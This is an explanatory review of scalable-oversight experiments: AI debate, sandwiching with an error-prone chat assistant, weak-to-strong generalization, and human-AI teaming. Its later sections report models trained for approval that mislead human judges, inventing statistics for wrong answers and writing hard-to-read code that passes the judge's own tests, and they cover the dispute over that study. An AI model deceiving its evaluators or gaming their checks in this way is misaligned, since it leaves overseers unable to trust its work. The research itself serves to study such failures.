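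Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and they took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Judges could ask questions and had no fixed time limit, and they decided when to stop. Each judge reported a probability for each answer and received a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

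Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. After two continuations, a judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Participants competed on a leaderboard, which gave them a reason to report their doubts honestly and to stop once they expected to learn little more.

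The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has read the story and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The team regarded this as a worst case of RLHF. When the experts were people, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were about a third shorter and on average revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. In consultancies, they would have scored higher by answering 50% and ending the session immediately. Their scores were low because, although usually right, they were sometimes very confident when wrong. Even in debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

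Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, most often by withholding a passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opposing debater could quote that passage. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Debate might therefore work even better with more skilled debaters and more patient judges, although a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat.

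The comparison with consultancy calls for caution because the team added that condition several months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed during that time. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, since the adviser is assigned to lie half the time. But judges who began with almost no idea of the answer reached 84% accuracy, and the team estimated that perfect judging would have reached about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers marked as correct.

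### Replacing the human debaters with models

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in both roles and found no advantage for debate. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

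In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, with transcripts of at most 900 words. The team chose the 21 human judges from 30 annotators, partly for how well they explained their decisions.

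| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A model judge with access to the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge who knew nothing and one who could read the whole story. Human judges were also fairly good at recognizing when they might be wrong. Their accuracy rose to 94% on the 65% of judgments in which they were most confident.

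Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were. In a tournament among 20 debaters, each built on one of four language models, the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer. Model judges were accordingly more accurate in debates between more persuasive models, but in consultancy they were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. The result suggests that training models to persuade judges could make debate more reliable and a single adviser less so. However, the team only selected arguments and did not train the models through debate. The models had also been trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

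### What made the difference

The experiments that found positive results after the null results of 2022 used longer debates, more skilled debaters, and judges who could not search the story. In the 2023 experiment, the judges could also question the debaters and were scored on their performance. Later tests make some of these differences more plausible than others as explanations for the positive results.

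Debate length looks like a weak explanation. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse as debates went on. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were equally accurate with one turn and two. Human judges may gain more from extra rounds, since Michael and colleagues traced many of their errors to stopping too soon, but none of these studies isolated that effect. Letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

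Incentives for judges are not a convincing explanation either. Parrish and colleagues had already rewarded judges for admitting doubt, and this mainly made them abstain more often.

Debater skill mattered when judges relied on the debate. This is consistent with GPT-4's weak use of evidence in 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo's better results, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. In 2022 the writers were competent, but their arguments did not help readers who could search the text.

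Genuine quotations were available from the start, but they later became the judge's only view of the story. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by giving a model judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent facts. It was most accurate with quotations alone, because any prose written by the debaters made the dishonest side more persuasive. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with hurried human readers. Khan's team kept the arguments because people would find a debate without them unnatural to read.

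The reversal therefore most likely occurred because the judge could no longer read the text. This made the debate valuable, but it also meant that the experiments were no longer testing the same thing. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who can look up the evidence, while the later ones tested whether a judge without the evidence can learn the truth from two people who have it and disagree.

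### Debate about problems the judge can see

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science exam questions, the judge and debaters had the same information, but the debaters were more capable.

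Debate beat consultancy both when the article was hidden from the judge and when nothing was hidden. When the article was hidden, debate also beat letting the judge guess, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate mostly lost its advantage over the judge answering alone. On text-only tasks of this kind, it helped a GPT-3.5 judge a little (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge less accurate. It also hurt the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

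Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. When it was the only adviser, a setup close to the chat assistance that Bowman and colleagues tested on people, judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges noticed the stronger model's mistakes much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Which setup is better depends on how often the model is wrong. It chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions where nothing was hidden, so even a small drop in the judges' accuracy when it was right could cancel a large gain when it was wrong.

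The 2026 paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found larger gains on hard programming and logic problems, again with models as judges. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The paper measured the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

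Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. On a programming problem, for example, the critic could name an input that would break the program, and the judge could work through that input. In the pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement without checking it. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and with only five pairings it is hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

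In the successful pairings, judges accepted bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Debate in this form looks much like the critiques that Saunders and colleagues tested in 2022, except that the critic may also say the answer is right.

Rebuttals could still matter for training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play*, judges were more accurate with models trained to debate than with pairs of separately trained consultants, even when each model gave a single statement with no rebuttal. Learning to win against an opponent apparently changed what the models said. Judge accuracy also rose as the debaters improved, as Khan and colleagues had hoped would happen with training.

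Michael and colleagues noted that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the story debates. A debater could usually expose a false claim by quoting a sentence from the story, just as a failing input exposes a faulty program. The problem should appear when a model can identify a wrong answer but cannot give any single reason why it is wrong, which is also when people would most need help.

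Theorists have kept working on that case. A summary hosted by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a dishonest debater can, with little effort, force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. One side breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it does not have to find the false one. The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the argument, including that small changes in those estimates do not overturn the conclusion. This resembles the robustness Barnes and Christiano had asked for, and it remains unclear how many real arguments have it.

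## Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In November 2022 Anthropic published the first experiment modeled on sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that was often wrong. Participants could question the assistant however they liked, but had to work out for themselves when to believe it. In the debate studies of the same year, judges read arguments prepared by hired writers rather than a model. Bowman and colleagues call their chat strategy trivial and offer it as a baseline for more elaborate ones.

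### An inner loop and an outer loop

The paper turns Cotra's proposal into a procedure with two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to make a model do a task well. They can use the oversight method the researchers are testing but get no help from experts, and they stop when they think the model's work is good enough. In the outer loop, experts check that work. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and run the inner loop again. In Cotra's medical example, doctors would grade the advice that people without medical training got from the model.

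The experts' judgments have to stay out of the inner loop because people overseeing a system that surpasses every expert would have no one to ask. They would have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the experiment in two ways. They kept the model fixed, so participants could get better answers from it only by talking to it. They also used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY, so answers could be checked against the datasets' answer keys instead of by experts. This let a small team run the experiment without training a model or hiring specialists. However, it limited the experiment to questions with one clear answer and left out the step in which a developer trains a model on the participants' judgments.

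### The participants and the assistant

Surge AI, a company that supplies data workers, recruited ten participants, five for each dataset. They earned at least $20 an hour and no bonus for correct answers, though the researchers thought everyone made a serious effort. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Without the assistant, they could not use any outside help, including web search. On MMLU, participants had no time limit and had to enter the question into the chat themselves. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole text, which the assistant received at the start. Participants could reset the conversation at any time, which erased it from the assistant's context but left it on their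 screen.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from 25%, a random guess among four options, to 100%. They then saw the correct answer.

The QuALITY instructions told participants that copying the assistant's answers would get them less than three-quarters of the questions right, and set a target of 80% or 90%. They also included some lessons from earlier users, such as that the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake could affect everything it wrote until the next reset.

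### Better than either alone

The table gives the accuracy in each condition, leaving out one participant per dataset who did unusually well without help.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person without the assistant | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people without the assistant | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved questions first | 61.9% | not tested |
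| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best model-only condition, the model wrote 20 chains of reasoning, a reward model picked one, and the model answered from it. On MMLU the model also had the five solved questions, which gave it a little expert help. People with the assistant still beat it by about 10 points on both datasets. All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with help, so the averages do not depend on one or two unusually skilled people.

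On QuALITY, the assistant helped time-limited readers close most of the accuracy gap with the "experts", who were readers with no time limit. On MMLU, the accuracy of a vote among four assisted people was still 12 points below the estimate for experts.

The scorer weights each participant's vote by confidence. A participant's stated confidence counts as the probability of the chosen option, and the other three options share the remainder equally. The scorer multiplies the four participants' probabilities for each option and picks the option with the largest product. If two people choose B at 42% confidence, a third chooses B at 25%, and the fourth chooses C at 80%, the scorer picks C.

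| Participant's choice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 42% | 0.193 | 0.420 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| B at 42% | 0.193 | 0.420 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| B at 25% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| C at 80% | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.067 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0029 | 0.0075 | 0.0006 |
| Share of the total | 5% | 25% | 64% | 5% |

C wins, although three of the four people chose B. The third person's guess has no effect, because it multiplies every option by the same number. A "certain" answer counts as 99% instead of 100%, because giving the other options a probability of zero would let one person rule them out regardless of everyone else's answers.

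### How people questioned the assistant

Participants kept notes on what worked. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". They also asked the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. The average MMLU conversation had 10.9 turns and two resets.

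A law question asked for the legal name of a deed restriction that allowed buyers to subdivide farmland only into lots of at least two acres for single-family homes. A participant first described the deed without listing the answer options, and the assistant called the restriction a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the options. After a reset, the participant asked what the options meant and which one fitted, and the assistant picked "negative covenant". After another reset, the participant gave it the whole scenario with all four options and got the same answer, which was correct.

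On QuALITY, participants mostly used the assistant to find passages. They asked it for quotations, or searched the story for an unusual term from its reply, such as "radium gun", and read the surrounding text. Hurried readers in the 2022 debate studies used quotations similarly, and benefited from them but not from the arguments. The assistant was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details.

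Even the quotations could be irrelevant. When a participant asked what a space captain had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace, the assistant correctly replied that the captain had let a pirate escape, but supported this with a passage about a love letter. The participant then checked the wrong options. When asked whether the captain was ever mugged, the assistant said yes and then described a battle with the pirate. The participant still chose the right answer, because the replies together fitted only one option.

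Cross-checking did not always work. One MMLU question asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. In separate conversations, the assistant rejected "laissez-faire" and then "authoritarian", and the participant chose "democratic". One reply called laissez-faire leadership the least productive, and the other said the same of authoritarian leadership. This contradiction was a warning sign, but a person who knew nothing about the experiment could not tell which reply to doubt, and both led away from the right answer.

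### Too much agreement, too much confidence

With the assistant, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Those levels are close to their accuracy, about 5 points too high on MMLU and 2 too low on QuALITY. The votes were much more overconfident. They reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions, but only 81% and 88% of those answers were correct. At 99% confidence, about one answer in each group should have been wrong, but about 16 were wrong on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY.

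Part of the explanation is that the votes multiply people's probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent. When four people choose the same option at just 60% confidence, the rule gives it a combined probability of more than 99%. But these four had all questioned the same assistant. If it repeated a false claim to each of them, their agreement added almost no evidence, yet the vote still counted their answers as four separate judgments. A developer who collected several assisted labels per item and treated agreement as proof of quality would make the same mistake.

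### How much weight the numbers can bear

A score of 75% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.3 points. Four people answered each set, which would halve the standard error if their mistakes were unrelated, but people tend to get the same questions wrong. If the standard error is 4.3 points and the model's score is treated as exact, the 10-point lead over the best model condition could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points. The gains over unaided individuals, 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, are at least 2.8 and 4.3 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for them.

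The benefit for groups on MMLU is less certain. Four people voting together scored 66% unaided, as good as the best model condition, and 78% with the assistant, a gain of only about 1.9 standard errors.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who scored 84% on MMLU without help, when the other four averaged 57%, and one who scored 89% on QuALITY, when the others averaged 49%. They thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. Leaving them out is defensible, because sandwiching requires judges who lack something the model can supply. But the unaided scores used to exclude people were also the baseline for measuring the gain, so dropping the highest ones lowered that baseline and removed two of the people the assistant was least likely to help. If both had done exactly as well with help as without, including them would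 cut the average gains to about 15 points on MMLU and 23 on QuALITY, and the main result would survive.

Showing participants the correct answers is a more serious departure from the inner loop, because it let them find out which ways of questioning worked. Real overseers would not have that feedback. The researchers argue that the questions were too varied for the answers to teach anyone reusable facts. Since everyone did the assisted questions first, practice should also have favored the unaided condition. Accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions. However, participants may have learned what they needed in the first few questions, such as not to trust the assistant's arithmetic. The design cannot show how they would have done without the answers, and the researchers recommend limiting practice to a different task in follow-up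 work.

The ban on web search also makes the assistant look more useful than it otherwise would. On MMLU, participants often asked it for facts or definitions that a search engine could have supplied.

### Did the model know more than it said?

Bowman and colleagues interpret the participants' gain over the model alone as some evidence of misalignment. If people could get better answers by questioning the assistant, it was capable of better answers than it gave when asked directly.

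The scores alone don't establish that participants drew anything new out of the model. On MMLU, an unaided person was wrong 42.8% of the time and the best model condition 34.4%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 15% of questions, so someone who always knew whether to keep their own answer or take the model's would score 85%. The real maximum would be lower, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but 75% could still be achievable this way. The conversations show participants both choosing among the model's answers and getting new ones from it. In the law question, rephrasing the request changed the assistant's answer to the correct one, while in the story about the space captain the participant sorted good replies from bad ones.

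### Replacing the person with a small model

The 2022 experiment improved people's judgments but did not use them to train a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained strong models on poor judgments, without giving the judge any help. They used a small language model as the judge in place of a non-expert.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labeled new examples, with mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, a copy of the larger model trained on the correct answers, which showed roughly how well it could do. They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

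performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would recover none of it.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Burns and colleagues think this works because a large pretrained model is already good at such tasks, and the labels only have to indicate which one to do.

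A new term in the training objective then rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, training in steps helped more, with each model supervising a slightly larger one.

The results were worst on the task closest to real oversight. When the student served as a reward model for ChatGPT's replies, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training in small steps did not help on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

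Students also learned their supervisors' errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to match the faulty labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but identifying that point required the correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did.

That may not carry over to human supervisors. A future model will have learned a lot about how people think, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to imitate than a small model's. This is the human simulator that Christiano, Cotra and Xu had worried about. As in sandwiching, the model tested had also learned from text by people who do these tasks well, which may have made its ability unusually easy to bring out.

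*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. The method's limits come mainly from the supervisor and the training objective. According to the paper, the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student should not train on its labels for too long.

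If that result applies to human labels, the confidence of the votes in the 2022 experiment matters as much as their accuracy. Used as training labels, the votes would have assigned 99% confidence to a set of MMLU answers of which nearly a fifth were wrong. Burns and colleagues suggested using their setup to compare oversight methods. One could, for instance, train one copy of a strong model on assisted labels and another on unassisted labels, and see which does better.

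The comparison would also measure the best Anthropic's assistant could do on these questions. This is unknown for the 2022 experiment because nobody trained the assistant on correct answers, so there is no way to tell how much of its ability the participants brought out.

### Do people still improve on the AI?

In 2022, even the best model condition got about a third of the questions wrong, leaving those for people to correct. Later systems make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people have more chances to overrule a correct answer. Jain and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people add less to a team when the AI alone performs better than they do.

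*ChatBench* (2025) compared people alone, AI models alone and people using the models, and the ranking of the three varied with the model and the dataset. In some cases people with a model did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than the model alone. They may have rejected correct answers or phrased their questions to the model badly. Predictions of joint accuracy based on the separate accuracies of the person and the model had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the actual results, so researchers need to test people and models together.

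People did improve on the AI in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), which tested assistants that look up information in a document. People working with an assistant were significantly more accurate than the same assistant alone, whether its model had 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Two-thirds of the participants said they preferred to answer from the assistant, and a quarter preferred to combine it with the source document. As on QuALITY, the assistants were imperfect and people could check them against a text.

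In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people improved on the AI by judging only the sentences where it was least confident. The team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. When people had search results and quoted evidence from the AI, their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Because these sentences were only about 15% of the total, the overall improvement on the AI was under 4 percentage points.

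Both figures need caution. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to report accuracy. The people who had the evidence also took part later than those who worked without it, and many may have had more practice. In a separate comparison that tested different people in each group at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This gain is smaller, but there is better evidence that the assistance caused it.

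On the safety tasks that Shi and colleagues tested in 2026, people assisted by an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Claude Sonnet's accuracy alone was 65.3%, 3.6 points higher than that of people who saw its candidate answers. Gemini's accuracy alone, inferred from the reported figures, was 63.4%, about a point lower than that of people to whom it offered subtasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the assisted groups because, on two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web only when they worked alone.

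Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing perfectly between the two would have given 78.0% accuracy, so there was plenty to gain. But people often missed the right answer even when the assistant offered it. In one dataset about deceptive models, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who picked an answer from the list picked the right one.

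The form of the help may partly explain the contrast with 2022. Bowman and colleagues' participants decided what to ask, could start again when a reply looked suspicious, and knew from constant feedback that the assistant was often wrong. The people in the 2026 study mostly reviewed what a model had already filled in, which on one dataset included answers to 96% of the subtasks. The tasks, models and participants also differed, so nobody can yet say how much the form of the help mattered.

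Shi and colleagues also tried using software to choose between the person's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the outcome was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources. The confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Replacing the person with a second model would have left less to gain from choosing, because Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with those of unaided people.

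## How the experiments compare, and what none of them tested

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used different tasks, judges and measures of success, so ranking them by their headline numbers would mean little. The table compares their designs instead. Ground truth is the correct answer, known to the researchers independently of the judge.

| Experiment | Assistance | What made judging hard | Ground truth | Did a model train on the assisted judgments? | Did anything try to mislead the judge? | Main effect |
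|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | Summaries of the parts | Length of the book | People who read the whole book | Yes | No | Readable summaries of novels, but no overall gain from labels higher in the tree |
| WebGPT | Quotations from web pages | Hours of research per question | None for most questions | Yes | Not deliberately, but training favored convincing quotations | Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time |
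| GopherCite | One exact quotation | Same as WebGPT | Little used outside one test of truthfulness | Yes | Same as WebGPT | 80% of answers to factual questions plausible and supported |
| Critiques | Model-written critiques | Long texts and hidden flaws | Flaws planted by the writers | No | Yes, people who wrote misleading summaries | 45% of planted flaws found, up from 27% |
| Written arguments | Quotations and arguments from people | Too little time to read | QuALITY answer key | No | Yes, writers paid to defend wrong answers | No gain from arguments beyond quotations |
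| Chat | Conversation with a model | Lack of knowledge or time | MMLU and QuALITY answer keys | No | No, but the assistant was often wrong | About 76% accuracy, up from 49–57% |

### Why chat helped on QuALITY when written arguments did not

The last two rows seem to conflict. Hurried readers of QuALITY stories gained nothing from arguments prepared by competent writers, but they gained 28 percentage points from talking to an assistant that often made mistakes. The two sets of experiments differed in at least six ways that could matter.

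| | Written arguments | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 2 | 4 |
| What judges had in the comparison condition | The text and quotations from both sides | The text only |
| Source of the help | Two writers defending opposite answers | One assistant trained to be helpful |
| Could judges ask questions? | No | Yes, and they could start again |
| Questions | Hard ones | A random sample, easy ones included |
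| Judges | In the second study, the 16 most accurate of 32 | The strongest of five left out of the results |

The comparison condition probably explains much of the conflict, because chat participants mostly used the assistant to find passages that quotations had already pointed out to judges in the argument studies. A fairer comparison is between the chat result and the gain from quotations, which did help readers in the first argument study. The different number of options also has to be taken out, since guessing scores 50% with two options and 25% with four. One common correction is

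(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On this scale, readers with only the text scored 0.25 to 0.40 in the first argument study and 0.31 in the chat study, so they started from similar positions. Quotations raised the score to between 0.45 and 0.48, while chat raised it to 0.69. Finding the passage may therefore account for part of the gain from chat, but probably not all of it, although chat participants also had five minutes instead of 90 seconds.

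The source of the help plausibly explains the rest. The assistant chose the correct answer 59% of the time when asked directly, so its opinion was useful evidence even before anyone questioned it. In the argument studies, judges saw a case for every answer, so they learned nothing from the fact that someone had defended a particular one. They had to work out which case was better, and the writers were about equally skilled.

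Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions in debates made no difference to accuracy, so being able to ask questions may have mattered less here than it seems. But their judges could not read the story, so the result may not apply. Chat participants may also have learned the assistant's habits from the feedback they got after each question they answered.

No study has isolated the effect of any of these differences. A direct test would have the same judges answer the same questions with the text alone, with quotations, with opposing arguments, and with a chat assistant, keeping the time limit and number of options fixed.

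### Better judgments and better models

None of the six experiments in the table showed both that assistance improved people's judgments and that training on those judgments produced a better model. The critique, argument and chat studies measured how well people judged, but did not train models on those judgments. The book summarizer, WebGPT and GopherCite projects trained models on assisted judgments, but did not test whether the assistance had made the judgments more accurate.

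Even if assistance makes labels more accurate, a model trained on them could be worse. Suppose unaided labelers choose the worse answer in 30% of comparisons, and their mistakes are random. With enough comparisons, a reward model can still learn the right preferences, because the better answer wins 70% of the time, whatever kind of answer it is. Now suppose assisted labelers are wrong only 10% of the time, but always about the same kind of flaw, which the assistant never mentions and which makes answers look better. The reward model will learn to prefer answers with that flaw, and reinforcement learning will make the flaw more common.

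No one had deliberately tested how training a model to win approval affects human judgment. WebGPT and GopherCite came closest, but neither team's main experiments measured whether selecting answers that people were likely to approve of made false ones harder to spot.

### A model that trained for approval

Two years later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers. The team kept two options per question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a dataset with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

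The team used three training signals. Two were reward models for QuALITY, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate research and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' replies. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding whether a program was correct.

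Human judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how their verdicts changed. It includes wrong outputs only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

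| Training signal | Rise in approval of all outputs | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

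Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on programming, though the abstract gives these figures as percentages. In relative terms, a wrong output became 50% to 62% more likely to be approved.

In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance. They approved more wrong answers and, it seems, fewer right ones. If half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, approval of right answers would have fallen by about 10 points.

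Judges used the full three minutes on QuALITY questions for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training, so carelessness does not explain the change. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the training signal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

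The trained models' errors were harder to see. When asked about the effects of making academic journals free to read, one model invented economic statistics to support the wrong answer, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training, but it passed every test the judge thought of. It also used hard-to-follow nested loops, while the earlier program had a separate checking function in which the judge could easily find the error.

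The team also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing. Similar probes had identified flawed code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) when the code came from a model deliberately trained to write it.

The judges had no critiques, opposing arguments or other help from a model, so the study tested the danger that scalable oversight is meant to address, but not whether the methods of 2021 and 2022 would reduce it. Wen and colleagues credit Saunders and colleagues with testing critiques on subtle, misleading errors, and note that most work on assistance has not done this.

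### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, which made the result more worrying than earlier demonstrations with models that researchers had set up to deceive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the paper but noticed that models they trained with its code chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

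The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model could not recognize a correct answer, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to raise the score.

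Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the training result for the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

In one test, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole cause of the original pattern, and the choice of model or prompt must also have mattered.

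Stable accuracy does not rule out misleading behavior either. In the original experiment, people approved more answers although correctness had barely changed, and Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge their retrained models. They also repeated only one of the three training runs. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

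The original team replied that the flawed supervision was deliberate. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long document either, and that truncating inputs is common in reinforcement learning software. They had not prompted the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. But as the critics point out, the paper did not mention these choices, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates at least knew which quotations were genuine. Readers could not have told from the original paper's description of its methods how little of the input the models received.

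This dispute does not undermine the measurements of human judgment. The trained models fooled people more often, even though those people, unlike the reward model, had the story. It is much less certain how often a well-built training process would have the same effect.

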